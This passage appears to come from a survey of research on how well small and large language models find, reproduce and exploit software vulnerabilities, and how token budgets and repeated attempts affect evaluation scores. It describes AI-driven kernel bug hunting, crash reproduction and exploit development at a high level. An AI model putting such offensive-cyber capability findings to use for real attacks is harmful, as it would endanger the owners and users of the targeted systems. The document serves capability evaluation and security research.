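With the scaffold, gpt-oss-20b stopped raising false alarms about this flaw, though it missed the real flaw in one of three runs. The review rounds probably explain much of the change, since they exist to reject weak reports. Three runs per model are too few for precise conclusions. The second experiment also counted a model as recognising the repair if it didn't report this particular flaw, even if it raised false alarms about other parts of the file.

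AISLE then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with gpt-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. The scan took ten hours and left hundreds of possible flaws after the automatic review. AISLE's staff ranked these by the scaffold's confidence score and examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of AI coding assistants. Several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and FreeBSD's security team began investigating another that seems to have been in the code for about 26 years. Fort says that this scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the tests cost less than $100 in total.

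This answers part of the critics' case, because a cheap model had found new bugs in a large program without anyone telling it where to look. Fort also argues that a full scan would have caught the Mythos flaw as often as the single-file test did, since the scaffold treats each file separately. He's right about how often the scaffold would flag it, but that report would be one of hundreds, and AISLE's staff would have read it only if it ranked among the top 30 to 40. A scaffold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of 35,000 files would produce 350 false reports.

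Besides the small model, the scanner used prompts that AISLE's experts had written to target memory errors in C, the type of flaw that Anthropic had showcased in FreeBSD. People and coding assistants made the final selection. Even with this help, the scanner reliably found only a handful of the flaws that AISLE's commercial system had discovered in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

How often Mythos raises false alarms is harder to establish. One of the few outside accounts comes from Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. Someone ran Mythos on curl's code and sent him the results. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he reports that it described about twenty bugs with barely any false positives, but found only one confirmed security flaw, which was of low severity. AISLE describes the results less favourably, noting that three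 of the five issues Mythos had labelled as confirmed were false positives. Both accounts can be accurate, because most of the twenty bugs weren't among those five. Developers had checked curl's code unusually thoroughly before the scan, so there may have been few serious flaws left to find.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits (working attacks that use a flaw), about seven months ahead of the previous trend and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos was better at finding flaws in real software. Project Glasswing's partners had reported many more flaws than usual, but they had also spent much more money looking for them.

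### HoF-Bench: 95 flaws and ten models

AISLE's first experiments covered only a few flaws. In July 2026, Simecek and colleagues, who all worked for or with AISLE, published a larger test called HoF-Bench. It measures whether other models can find 95 publicly known flaws that AISLE's own system had already discovered in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and curl.

For each flaw, the scaffold receives a copy of the project from before the repair and a list of one to seven files to examine. The list always includes the main file that contains the flaw. In half of the lists, the files total no more than 911 lines of code. The models don't receive the description of the flaw or its repair.

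All ten models used the same scaffold, which resembles nano-analyzer. A model could report up to five flaws in one pass, and three rounds of review and a final decision determined which reports were kept. Each model made four passes over every flaw with a briefing and four without. Another model, GPT-5.6 terra, then compared the remaining reports with the known flaw, without being told which model had written them. It gave credit only if a report identified the right code, the cause of the flaw, the conditions for an attack and the damage an attack could do.

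The table shows how many flaws each model found at least once in four passes, in whichever of the two setups it found more.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Flaws found, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 luna | undisclosed | undisclosed | 65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 62 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | undisclosed | undisclosed | 58 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | undisclosed | undisclosed | 56 |
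| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 52 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | undisclosed | undisclosed | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | undisclosed | undisclosed | 47 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 40 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 6.5 billion | 38 |

The largest open-weight model did best among the five with known sizes, and gpt-oss-120b found 12 more flaws than gpt-oss-20b. But Mistral Small 4, which has more than five times as many total parameters as gpt-oss-20b, found two fewer flaws than it did. Qwen 3.6 nearly matched gpt-oss-120b despite having the fewest active parameters of the five. Size was therefore a useful guide to performance within the gpt-oss family but a poor one across families, much as it is on other tests of reasoning.

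Every model found more flaws with repeated passes, about 12 to 20 more with four passes than with one. Combining different models also helped, because they missed different flaws. One pass each by the four leading models found 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 for four passes by GPT-5.6 luna. All ten models together found 85.

The optional parts of the scaffold made little difference. The briefing raised the combined total for the ten models from 493 to 514 out of a possible 950, which could be due to chance, and it also produced more reports for someone to read. Using all the review rounds instead of just the first raised the total across both setups, with and without the briefing, from 974 to 1,007. Simecek and colleagues never tested the models without the basic scaffold, so their results can't show how much it contributed and don't contradict the large effect that Riegler and colleagues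 measured.

The programming language mattered more. The median model found 81 percent of the flaws in JavaScript code, 63 percent in PHP and only 31 percent in C. Simecek and colleagues suggest that the evidence for a flaw in JavaScript or PHP is usually in the files being examined, while in C it often depends on what many other parts of the program have already done. Operating systems consist largely of C code, so the average score over all 95 flaws probably overstates how well these models would do on the kind of software Anthropic was most worried about.

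Several features of the benchmark make its scores hard to apply to real searches. The list of target files removes most of the work of locating a flaw. AISLE discovered all the flaws and also designed the scaffold, so the benchmark may favour the kinds of flaws that AISLE's approach is good at finding. The flaws are also public, so some models may have seen them in training. Simecek and colleagues acknowledge these problems and have released their data so that others can check their choices.

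The benchmark also measures only recall, the share of known flaws that a model finds. Every task contains a real flaw, so a model can't lose points for calling safe code dangerous. On average, the models produced three or four distinct reports for each known flaw they found. Some of the extra reports may describe other real flaws, but nobody has checked them. In a normal search, most files would contain no serious flaw, so the share of useless reports would probably be higher.

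The biggest omission for the argument about Mythos is that Simecek and colleagues used only small or cheap models to look for flaws, and no leading model. If a leading model had found 67 flaws with the same scaffold, GPT-5.6 luna would have almost matched it, but if the leading model had found 93, GPT-5.6 luna would have found about 30 percent fewer. HoF-Bench shows that cheap models can recognise many real flaws, but it can't show how much anyone would lose by using them instead of Mythos.

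### Searching Windows without a target

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) later compared seven leading and cheaper models on a much less guided search. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, they gave the models 12 parts of the Windows kernel. Microsoft doesn't publish their source code, so the models had to work from binaries, the compiled files that a computer runs. The prompt named the binary but didn't indicate where a flaw might be or what type to look for.

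The scaffold gave each model two main tools, a disassembler that turned the binary back into something closer to readable code and a debugger that showed what the kernel was doing as it ran. The model could also write programs and run them on a test machine. To get credit for a bug, it had to submit a program that crashed the kernel and explain the cause. The researchers reran every submission on fresh machines, and GPT-6 Sol judged whether the explanation fitted the crash and whether the bug was new. Each model could write up to 3 million tokens per target.

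| Model | Weights | Unique bugs | Model cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | closed | 116 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 56 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | closed | 25 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | open | 19 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 15 | $165 |
| GLM 5.3 | open | 13 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | closed | 4 | $23 |

GPT-6 Luna, in the last row, is a different model from GPT-5.6 luna, which came first on HoF-Bench, though OpenAI sells both as cheap alternatives to its best models. No model took part in both studies, so no single model fell from first place to last. But the newer Luna's poor result suggests that a cheap model's success with supplied files may not carry over to an open-ended search.

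The bugs in the study traced back to 154 functions, and each model examined between 47 and 89 percent of them. GLM 5.3 examined 113 of these functions but found bugs in only 13, while Claude Opus 5 examined 90 and found bugs in 52. Reading a flawed function was not enough for a model to find the bug when nobody had told it that something was wrong with the function.

The difference in results came largely from the experiments that followed. The number of bugs a model found is

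unique bugs = experiments × crashes per experiment × unique bugs per crash

GPT-6 Sol found 116 unique bugs to GLM 5.3's 13, mainly because its experiments caused crashes far more often. It ran only 5 percent more experiments on the test machines (about 13,300 to GLM 5.3's 12,600) but caused 431 crashes to GLM 5.3's 76, or 5.4 times as many per experiment. It also found about 1.6 times as many unique bugs per crash. Multiplying 1.05, 5.4 and 1.6 gives the roughly ninefold difference in unique bugs.

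Kim and colleagues also tested the effect of the tools by running GPT-6 Sol again with 2 million tokens per target. It found an average of 70 bugs with the usual disassembler and 23 without it, a drop of 67 percent. A scaffold can therefore make a large difference to a leading model as well as a tiny one. Even without the disassembler and with a smaller token budget, though, GPT-6 Sol found more bugs than any open-weight model did with the full set of tools.

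This result is strong evidence of a gap between those particular models, but weaker evidence about size, because the study compares open with closed models and some open-weight models are very large. Each model had only one attempt at each target. In repeated runs, GPT-6 Sol's totals varied by up to 21 percent, far too little to explain its lead, but the order of the open-weight models could easily change. All three open-weight models ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding software, and another scaffold might have suited them better. An OpenAI grant supported the experiments and an OpenAI model judged the results, though people corrected some of its decisions and it performed well in separate accuracy tests.

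### Turning a known flaw into a crash

*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, University of Alicante, 2026) looked at one part of the work more closely. It used ten tasks from CyberGym, a benchmark based on real flaws. In each task, the model receives a program's source code and a description of the flaw. It must then produce an input file that crashes the original program but not the repaired one.

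The researchers tested twelve versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on a single graphics card, with three runs per task. The models solved six fairly easy tasks in 85 percent of runs. The other four tasks showed differences between the models, which solved them in only 19 percent of runs overall. The table leaves out four compressed versions of Qwen 3.5 models.

| Model | Total parameters | Easier tasks solved, out of 18 runs | Harder tasks solved, out of 12 runs |
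|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 4 billion | 14 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 9 billion | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 27 billion | 17 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 35 billion (3 billion active) | 13 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 27 billion | 17 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 35 billion (3 billion active) | 17 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 17 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, 8-bit version | 27 billion | 13 | 8 |

No model with fewer than 27 billion parameters solved a harder task, and García-Carrasco and colleagues describe size as a threshold. The evidence for a threshold is thin. Among the Qwen 3.5 models, including the compressed versions, 7 of 96 runs on the harder tasks succeeded. If those seven successes had been spread at random across the runs, there would have been about a 12 percent chance that none fell in the 24 runs with the two smallest models. The researchers also had no small models from the two newer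 generations. A newer 9-billion-parameter model might well solve one of these tasks, since the 27-billion-parameter model went from one success to four in a single generation.

If there is a threshold, it doesn't apply to active parameters. The 35B-A3B models use only 3 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the 4-billion-parameter model, but they solved as many harder tasks as the dense 27-billion-parameter models of the same generation. They also finished much faster, which mattered because each run had a two-hour limit. The standard version of Qwen 3.8 27B ran out of time in seven of its 12 runs on the harder tasks, and at least two of the 8-bit version's four extra successes depended on its greater speed.

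The runs often failed for simple reasons. Almost every run that the researchers read closely had identified the faulty function and the missing check, but producing a valid file that reached the flaw was difficult. In one task, the file had to begin with a particular signature. 13 of 36 runs never got the first byte of that signature right, and all 13 failed. One of them submitted 243 different files with the same wrong byte. Another run made the same mistake 27 times, then inspected its file, corrected the byte and solved the task immediately.

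A scaffold could have caught this error with a basic check of the file format, without any improvement in the model. The check would have helped mainly the runs whose analysis of the flaw was already correct. But eight runs that used a correct signature still failed.

### How far small models get at each stage

These studies seem to disagree because they test different parts of the same job. To exploit a software flaw, a person or AI system first has to recognise it, which may mean finding it among millions of lines of code. They then have to prove the flaw is real and build an attack around it. A small model can be good at one of these steps and hopeless at another.

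Small models do best at recognising a flaw in code that someone has already selected. The FreeBSD test and HoF-Bench both support this, at least for common types of mistake. Small models are weaker at recognising when code is safe. An evaluator can easily test for this by including repaired versions of the same code, as AISLE did after Brower's objection. Without them, a model may score highly partly because it tends to answer "vulnerable" to everything.

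A scaffold can send a model every file in turn, so the model doesn't have to choose where to look for flaws. This works better with a cheap model, because scanning every file costs less, but it is limited by the work of sorting the reports afterwards. AISLE's FreeBSD scan was cheap largely because the model was cheap to run, and the $100 didn't include the time AISLE's staff spent on the top 30 to 40 findings. The fairest way to settle this part of the dispute would be to scan the same program with Mythos and a small model, using the same scaffold and the same amount of human review, but nobody has yet published such a comparison.

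Small models fall further behind when they have to prove a flaw by causing a crash. The 1.2-billion-parameter model couldn't do it without handmade inputs, and the smallest Qwen models managed it only on the easier tasks. A crash is the most useful evidence for an evaluator, because a computer can check it and a model can't get credit for a plausible but false explanation.

The evidence on exploitation is the least complete, but it favours the leading models. After the FreeBSD test, AISLE told seven of the models which protections were missing and asked how an attacker might use the flaw. All seven described a reasonable general approach. AISLE then pointed out that the full attack was too large for the available space. Mythos had solved this by splitting the attack into 15 parts, but none of the other models suggested this. Some proposed alternatives that Fort considered promising, but AISLE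 never tested whether they worked.

Mythos's attacks, by contrast, have had some independent testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview could exploit systems with weak security. It planned to test the model's successors on better-protected networks with active defenders, which are closer to what an attacker would face at a well-run company.

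## Inference budgets: how more computation changes the comparison

A scaffold can keep a model working on a task until the model succeeds, gives up or reaches the evaluator's token limit. If the limit comes first, the evaluator records a failure, even though the model might have succeeded with a few million more tokens. Token limits therefore affect scores and may affect small and large models differently.

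### One long attempt or many short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens per task can use them all on one attempt or split them into ten attempts of a million each. In one long attempt, the model can build on its earlier work by running a program, reading the error and changing its approach. In separate attempts, it has to repeat the early work each time, but a bad start ruins only that attempt.

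Long attempts also reach the limit of the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. Evaluators handle this with compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier steps and continues from the summary. The model loses any details the summary leaves out.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, measured when a long attempt stops being worthwhile. They gave four coding agents 14 open-ended problems, such as speeding up GPU code, and let each session use up to 100 million tokens. Every submission received a numerical score. They compared the best solutions from different sessions and budgets, then converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of having the better solution.

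They used independent attempts as their baseline because the gain from these follows from simple probability. Suppose one set contains n attempts and another contains m, all by the same agent. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best of the n + m, so the odds that it comes from the first set are n to m. The first set's lead is therefore

Elo lead = 400 × log10(n/m)

Ten times as many attempts give a lead of 400 points, whatever the task.

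Within a single session, several agents initially gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so continuing was better than starting again. Their gains then slowed, and with all 14 problems combined, every agent was gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase by the largest budgets. On one packing puzzle, the researchers used the point where gains fell below 400 to split 100 million tokens into three sessions. The three sessions beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355, which correspond to having the better solution about 82 and 89 percent of the time. The best number of sessions will differ for other tasks and agents.

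### Success against tokens

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from AISI, is the broadest study of token budgets, covering 12 leading models and seven benchmarks. The main experiment tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five of the benchmarks. For the other two, both on cybersecurity, the researchers reused earlier AISI results from an overlapping group of models.

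Each model in the main experiment made five attempts at every task under each of two conditions. In one, the model received feedback from the scaffold on whether each answer was right. In the other, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. Within each attempt, the model could keep submitting answers until it ran out of tokens or another model judged that it was repeating itself.

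The researchers then plotted the share of attempts that had produced a correct answer by each token count, so one set of long runs also gives a score for every smaller budget. The table shows how much the average score rose between the budget evaluators typically use and the study's cap. Where typical budgets vary, the table uses the highest.

| Benchmark | Main content | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested cap (tokens) | Gain in points |
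|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | computer tasks using typed commands | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

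The two large gains are uncertain. They varied so much between models that the study's margins, 11.0 and 10.4 points, are almost as large as the gains. The FrontierMath figure also comes from only 12 problems, some of which may have been in newer models' training data.

AISI's blog post on the same research, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 percent on software tasks (TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro). This seems to contradict the SWE-Bench Pro result, mainly because the table starts that benchmark at 16 million tokens, after most of the improvement has already happened.

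The blog post's 25 percent is also probably a relative increase. The post gives a similar figure, 22 percent, for mathematics and academic questions. That can't mean 22 percentage points, because the study found gains of only about 12 points on those benchmarks over the same or wider ranges. At the cap, models solved about two-thirds of the tasks on both software benchmarks, so a relative gain of 25 percent ending there would be about 13 points.

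Cybersecurity scores kept rising for longer, with all ten models still improving at 50 million tokens on AISI's 71 capture-the-flag challenges. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study by AISI and the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Models solved around 8 percent of the tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million.

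Harder tasks need bigger budgets partly because they involve more work. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI gives a rough scale of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. The relationship AISI fitted to its data rises more slowly, implying that an hour-long task needs at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. Both imply that a fixed budget will cut off the longest tasks first.

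The AISI study compares generations of models, not sizes. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish parameter counts for the models in it, so a newer model that did better might be larger, smaller or the same size. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. On the hacking challenges, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, they also improved faster as their budgets grew. A small budget can therefore hide much of the difference between two models. An evaluator needs models of known size to find out whether it also hides differences due to size.

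### Two sizes at three settings

The gpt-oss models let evaluators choose low, medium or high reasoning effort, which changes how many tokens the model produces before it answers. Medium is the default, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical benchmarks. OpenAI published scores at all three settings, and some of them appear below. In these tests, the model used tools only on SWE-bench Verified, which has it repair real software.

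| Benchmark | 20b low | 20b medium | 20b high | 120b low | 120b medium | 120b high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 37.1 | 72.1 | 91.7 | 50.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.8 | 66.0 | 71.5 | 67.1 | 73.1 | 80.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.2 | 7.0 | 10.9 | 5.2 | 8.6 | 14.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 37.4 | 53.2 | 60.7 | 47.9 | 52.6 | 62.4 |
| HealthBench | 40.4 | 41.8 | 42.5 | 53.0 | 55.9 | 57.6 |

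OpenAI's full table has 19 rows, some of which repeat a benchmark with tools. At high effort, which uses more tokens, gpt-oss-20b beats gpt-oss-120b at its default effort on 10 rows and ties on another. When both models use high effort, the smaller one wins only on the 2025 AIME with tools, by 98.7 to 97.9.

The result depends on the type of task. The small model at high effort beats the large model at its default setting in every mathematics and competitive programming comparison. It loses on MMLU and in all three health comparisons. On the main HealthBench test, its best score is more than 10 points below the large model's worst. These results fit the earlier finding that small models lack stored facts and can't recover them by reasoning for longer.

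Outside tests also show that extra reasoning helps unevenly. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b on 160 problems about finding the best explanation for something. High effort raised accuracy from 53.8 to 69.2 percent on the third of the problems that people found hardest, but only from 82.5 to 86.3 percent overall. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that the same model gained 3 to 5 percent on FRAMES, a knowledge-heavy benchmark, when effort rose from low to medium, but did not improve further at high effort.

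More effort can make models perform worse. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation* (2025), models estimated how thoroughly a set of software tests covered what it was meant to test. Both gpt-oss models became less accurate as effort rose. Their reliability scores also fell, from 93.8 to 85.4 percent for the smaller model and from 96.6 to 93.4 percent for the larger. An evaluator who tested only the highest setting would have underestimated both models, especially the smaller one's reliability.

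Ruiloba Portilla compared how fast the two models improve. For each benchmark, he calculated

slope = (score at high effort − score at low effort) / log10(tokens at high effort / tokens at low effort)

The slope is the number of points a model gains for each tenfold increase in tokens. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's slope was 5.15 times the smaller's. On tau2-bench, which tests tool use in customer service, the smaller model gained more per token. The larger model scored higher at every token budget plotted.

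The ratio of 5.15 is weak evidence of a large difference, since it could come from slopes of 10.3 and 2 points or from slopes of 1.03 and 0.2, which would hardly matter. Each slope is also calculated from only two scores, so a small error in either score could change the ratio substantially. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the larger model tends to gain more on harder benchmarks. That is plausible, since a small model that can't do a task at all gains little from more tokens, but two models and a handful of benchmarks are too few to establish a general rule.

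### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

If a small model can sometimes match a large one by using more tokens, it should be possible to estimate how much inference compute can replace a given amount of training compute. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson proposed a rule of thumb that a developer could cut training compute by about a factor of ten by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their caveat that the amount varies too much between techniques and fields for a precise general figure.

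Ruiloba Portilla checked the rule against published results for many models. He grouped the models by training compute, averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use, and read off how many tokens each group needed to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but

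log10(1,600,000 / 111,300) = log10(14.4) = 1.16

An exchange rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude would mean 25 times as many tokens, not 14. A 14-fold increase is about 1.15 orders of magnitude, which is still within Villalobos and Atkinson's range but suggests that the exchange takes fewer extra tokens than the post claims.

Inference compute may increase less than the number of tokens, because a model trained with less compute often has fewer active parameters and so uses less computation per token. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about 3.2 times fewer parameters, so using 14.4 times as many tokens would take only 4.5 times as much inference compute. Real models depart widely from that rule, so this example shows only that the ratio of tokens can differ from the ratio of compute.

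Release dates create a bigger problem, because each group mixes models from different years. The token counts appear to be totals for the whole benchmark, which has 198 questions. If each model answered every question once, the lower-compute group used about 8,000 tokens per question and the higher-compute group about 560. Few reasoning models write as little as 560 tokens per question, so the comparison may be largely between newer models trained to reason and older, larger models that weren't. Letting one of the older small models write more wouldn't produce the same improvement. The exchange rate partly reflects what developers learned about training between the two sets of releases.

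This problem doesn't arise with the gpt-oss models, because OpenAI released them together. On GPQA Diamond, the smaller model at high effort scores between the larger model's low and medium settings, so extra tokens can replace some training compute on that benchmark. On HealthBench, the smaller model doesn't reach the larger model's lowest score at any setting, so we can't calculate how many tokens would replace a given amount of training compute.

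### Does this undermine compute thresholds?

The philosopher Toby Ord warns that rapid growth in the compute used to run models could undermine rules based on training compute (Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, 2025, and a later version, GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*). A model that falls below a legal threshold might behave like one well above it if someone uses enough compute to run it.

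Ruiloba Portilla considers an extreme version of the worry, in which a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27. If each order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.16 orders of magnitude of inference compute to replace, this would require about 3,000 times as many tokens, and the added tokens would have to keep improving performance across that whole range. His data suggest that they wouldn't, because in every period he examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute reached higher scores.

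That reasonably answers the extreme version, but a much smaller shift would still matter. A tenfold gain would take a model from 10^24 FLOP to the equivalent of 10^25, where the EU presumes systemic risk. Ruiloba Portilla also used mostly question-and-answer tests and didn't study repeated attempts. AISI found some of the most persistent gains on long hacking tasks, where a model can check its own work, so his data provide the least evidence about the tasks where Ord's worry is strongest.

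Ord's second worry is about extra inference during training. A developer could let a model think for a long time, train a new model of the same size on the best results, and repeat. The capability would then be available without the long thinking time, and no one could detect it from parameter count or a one-off estimate of inference budget. Ruiloba Portilla finds no direct evidence that developers have made this cycle work. He also finds that running a standard set of tests to a given score gets about 73 times cheaper each year, although other ways of averaging give anything from 27 to 32,000. Generating this kind of training data is clearly getting cheaper, but the rate is very uncertain.

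### The mathematics of repeated attempts

Separate attempts are the simplest way to spend more inference compute. If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a whole benchmark, the evaluator calculates this for each task and averages the results, because the average success rate on one attempt isn't enough. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance on every task. With ten attempts, it will solve 1 − 0.8^10 of them, or about 89 percent. If it instead has a 50 percent chance on 40 percent of the tasks and no chance on the rest, its average for one attempt is still 20 percent, but it will solve only about 40 percent of the tasks with ten attempts, and more attempts won't raise that further.

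If a small model solves a task 5 percent of the time and a large model solves it 50 percent of the time, the small model needs 14 attempts to have about the same chance of solving it at least once, since 1 − 0.95^14 is 51 percent. If the large model has ten times as many active parameters and the attempts are equally long, those 14 attempts take only 1.4 times as much compute as the large model's single attempt. But if the small model's chance is zero, no number of attempts will be enough. Evaluators can't distinguish a low chance from zero by a low score on one attempt, so they need several attempts at each task.

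Putting the observed success rate straight into the formula also gives a biased estimate. If a model made n attempts at a task and c were correct, the standard unbiased estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, this gives 92 percent for five attempts, while the simple formula gives 83. The estimate also requires at least k attempts. To estimate pass@10, McFadyen and colleagues combined the five attempts from each feedback condition. An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers within its share of the budget was correct.

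They used this method to test whether ten short attempts beat one long attempt with the same total budget. The middle columns give average success rates at each benchmark's cap, and the last column gives the total budget at which ten short attempts began to do better.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Ten attempts win from |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
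| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Splitting the budget helped most on the two benchmarks where the model only has to write an answer. On the others, the model must explore files or run programs before it can make progress, so an attempt that stops early achieves almost nothing. Newer models gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath three of the six did worse. An evaluator who used only short attempts would therefore measure a smaller gap between older and newer models.

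### Someone has to pick the right answer

A pass@k score counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. In real use, someone has to identify the successful attempt. This is easy when a program can check the answer, for example by running tests or seeing whether a file causes a crash. The extra flaws that models found through repeated passes on HoF-Bench had no such check, so a user would have to separate them from the false reports.

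The same problem affects long attempts. In the AISI study, an attempt got credit if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When the researchers scored only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Feedback helped most where the model had no other way to check its answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting more answers added 25.2 points when the scaffold reported whether they were right, and 9.3 when it didn't.

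An imperfect checker hurts weak models more than strong ones. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5 percent of wrong ones. In 100 attempts, a small model that is right 2 percent of the time will produce an average of 2 correct answers and 4.9 wrong ones that the checker accepts, so only 29 percent of the accepted answers are correct. For a large model that is right 40 percent of the time, the figure is 93 percent. Two models could therefore have similar pass@k scores after many attempts but differ greatly in how much a user can trust their accepted answers.

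Marking errors can also raise pass@k. McFadyen and colleagues used an older model, GPT-4o-mini, to mark two of their benchmarks, then checked a sample with two stronger models. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers, far too few to explain the gain from ten attempts. On HealthBench, its marks were often more than 0.2 too high or too low on a scale where 0.38 counted as a pass. The researchers argue that these errors cancel out because they go equally in both directions. They would cancel out in an average, but pass@10 needs only one passing mark, so errors in the model's favour have more effect. These errors probably account for some of HealthBench's 28-point gain.

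### Choosing a budget and checking a plateau

AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at small budgets, because very short attempts nearly always fail. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI recommends looking for the lowest point.

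For safety testing, that point can be too low. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. Runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average. If cost is proportional to the limit, a success costs $8 at the smaller limit and $33 at the larger. A thief looking for easy targets might prefer the smaller limit, but an attacker who needs to break into one particular system would pay for the larger. Evaluators should therefore start with the budget the relevant attacker could afford, and use cost per success to describe what is economical within that budget.

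A workable rule is to double the budget until it reaches what the attacker could afford or the last doubling adds less to the score than an amount fixed in advance. If the evaluator's money runs out first, the score is a lower bound and the report should include the curve of score against budget. One set of runs at the largest budget also shows the score at every smaller one, so doubling needn't require new tests. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of AISI's 71 hacking challenges would cost about $3,550 per model.

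McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if its slope over the last doubling is less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens:

slope at the cap = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log10(2)

Since log10(2) is about 0.3, the last doubling has to add less than 0.3 points. This is a strict test for small benchmarks. With 100 tasks and five attempts each, two late successes make the curve count as rising. On the 12 FrontierMath problems, one is enough. An evaluator with few tasks should report the number of late successes and give the label little weight.

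The test setup may also cause a flat curve. The evaluator can check for this by looking at how the failed attempts ended and changing one part of the setup at a time.

| What the evaluator sees | Possible cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Many failures hit a limit on time, turns or tokens | The limit stopped useful work | Raise that limit |
| Failures end early with repeated answers | The model is stuck, or the scaffold stopped it too soon | Split the budget into fresh attempts, or change the scaffold |
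| Scores fall after compaction | The summary dropped something important | Keep more of the earlier text |
| Correct answers appear, then disappear | The model can't tell which answer is right | Add a checker, if real users would have one |
| Every task either always succeeds or always fails | The model may have reached its limit | Try better tools or fine-tuning before accepting this |

The small gain on SWE-Bench Pro needs this kind of check. When the models got no feedback, only 7.9 percent of attempts used all their tokens, and the rest ended because the model was repeating itself, so raising the cap again could help very few attempts. Splitting the budget into ten attempts added about 3 points, which means the flat curve for single attempts slightly understated what the models could do. On HealthBench, ten attempts improved on the flat curve by much more, even allowing for the marking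 errors.

Two models' scores can also plateau for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both stopped improving before 100 million tokens. Sonnet seems to have stopped because it couldn't do the later steps, while Mythos had already completed most of the attack. If a small model's score plateaus at a low level, more tokens of the same kind probably won't help, and the evaluator has to change something else, such as the tools or the model's parameters.

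## Fine-tuning: what further training brings out

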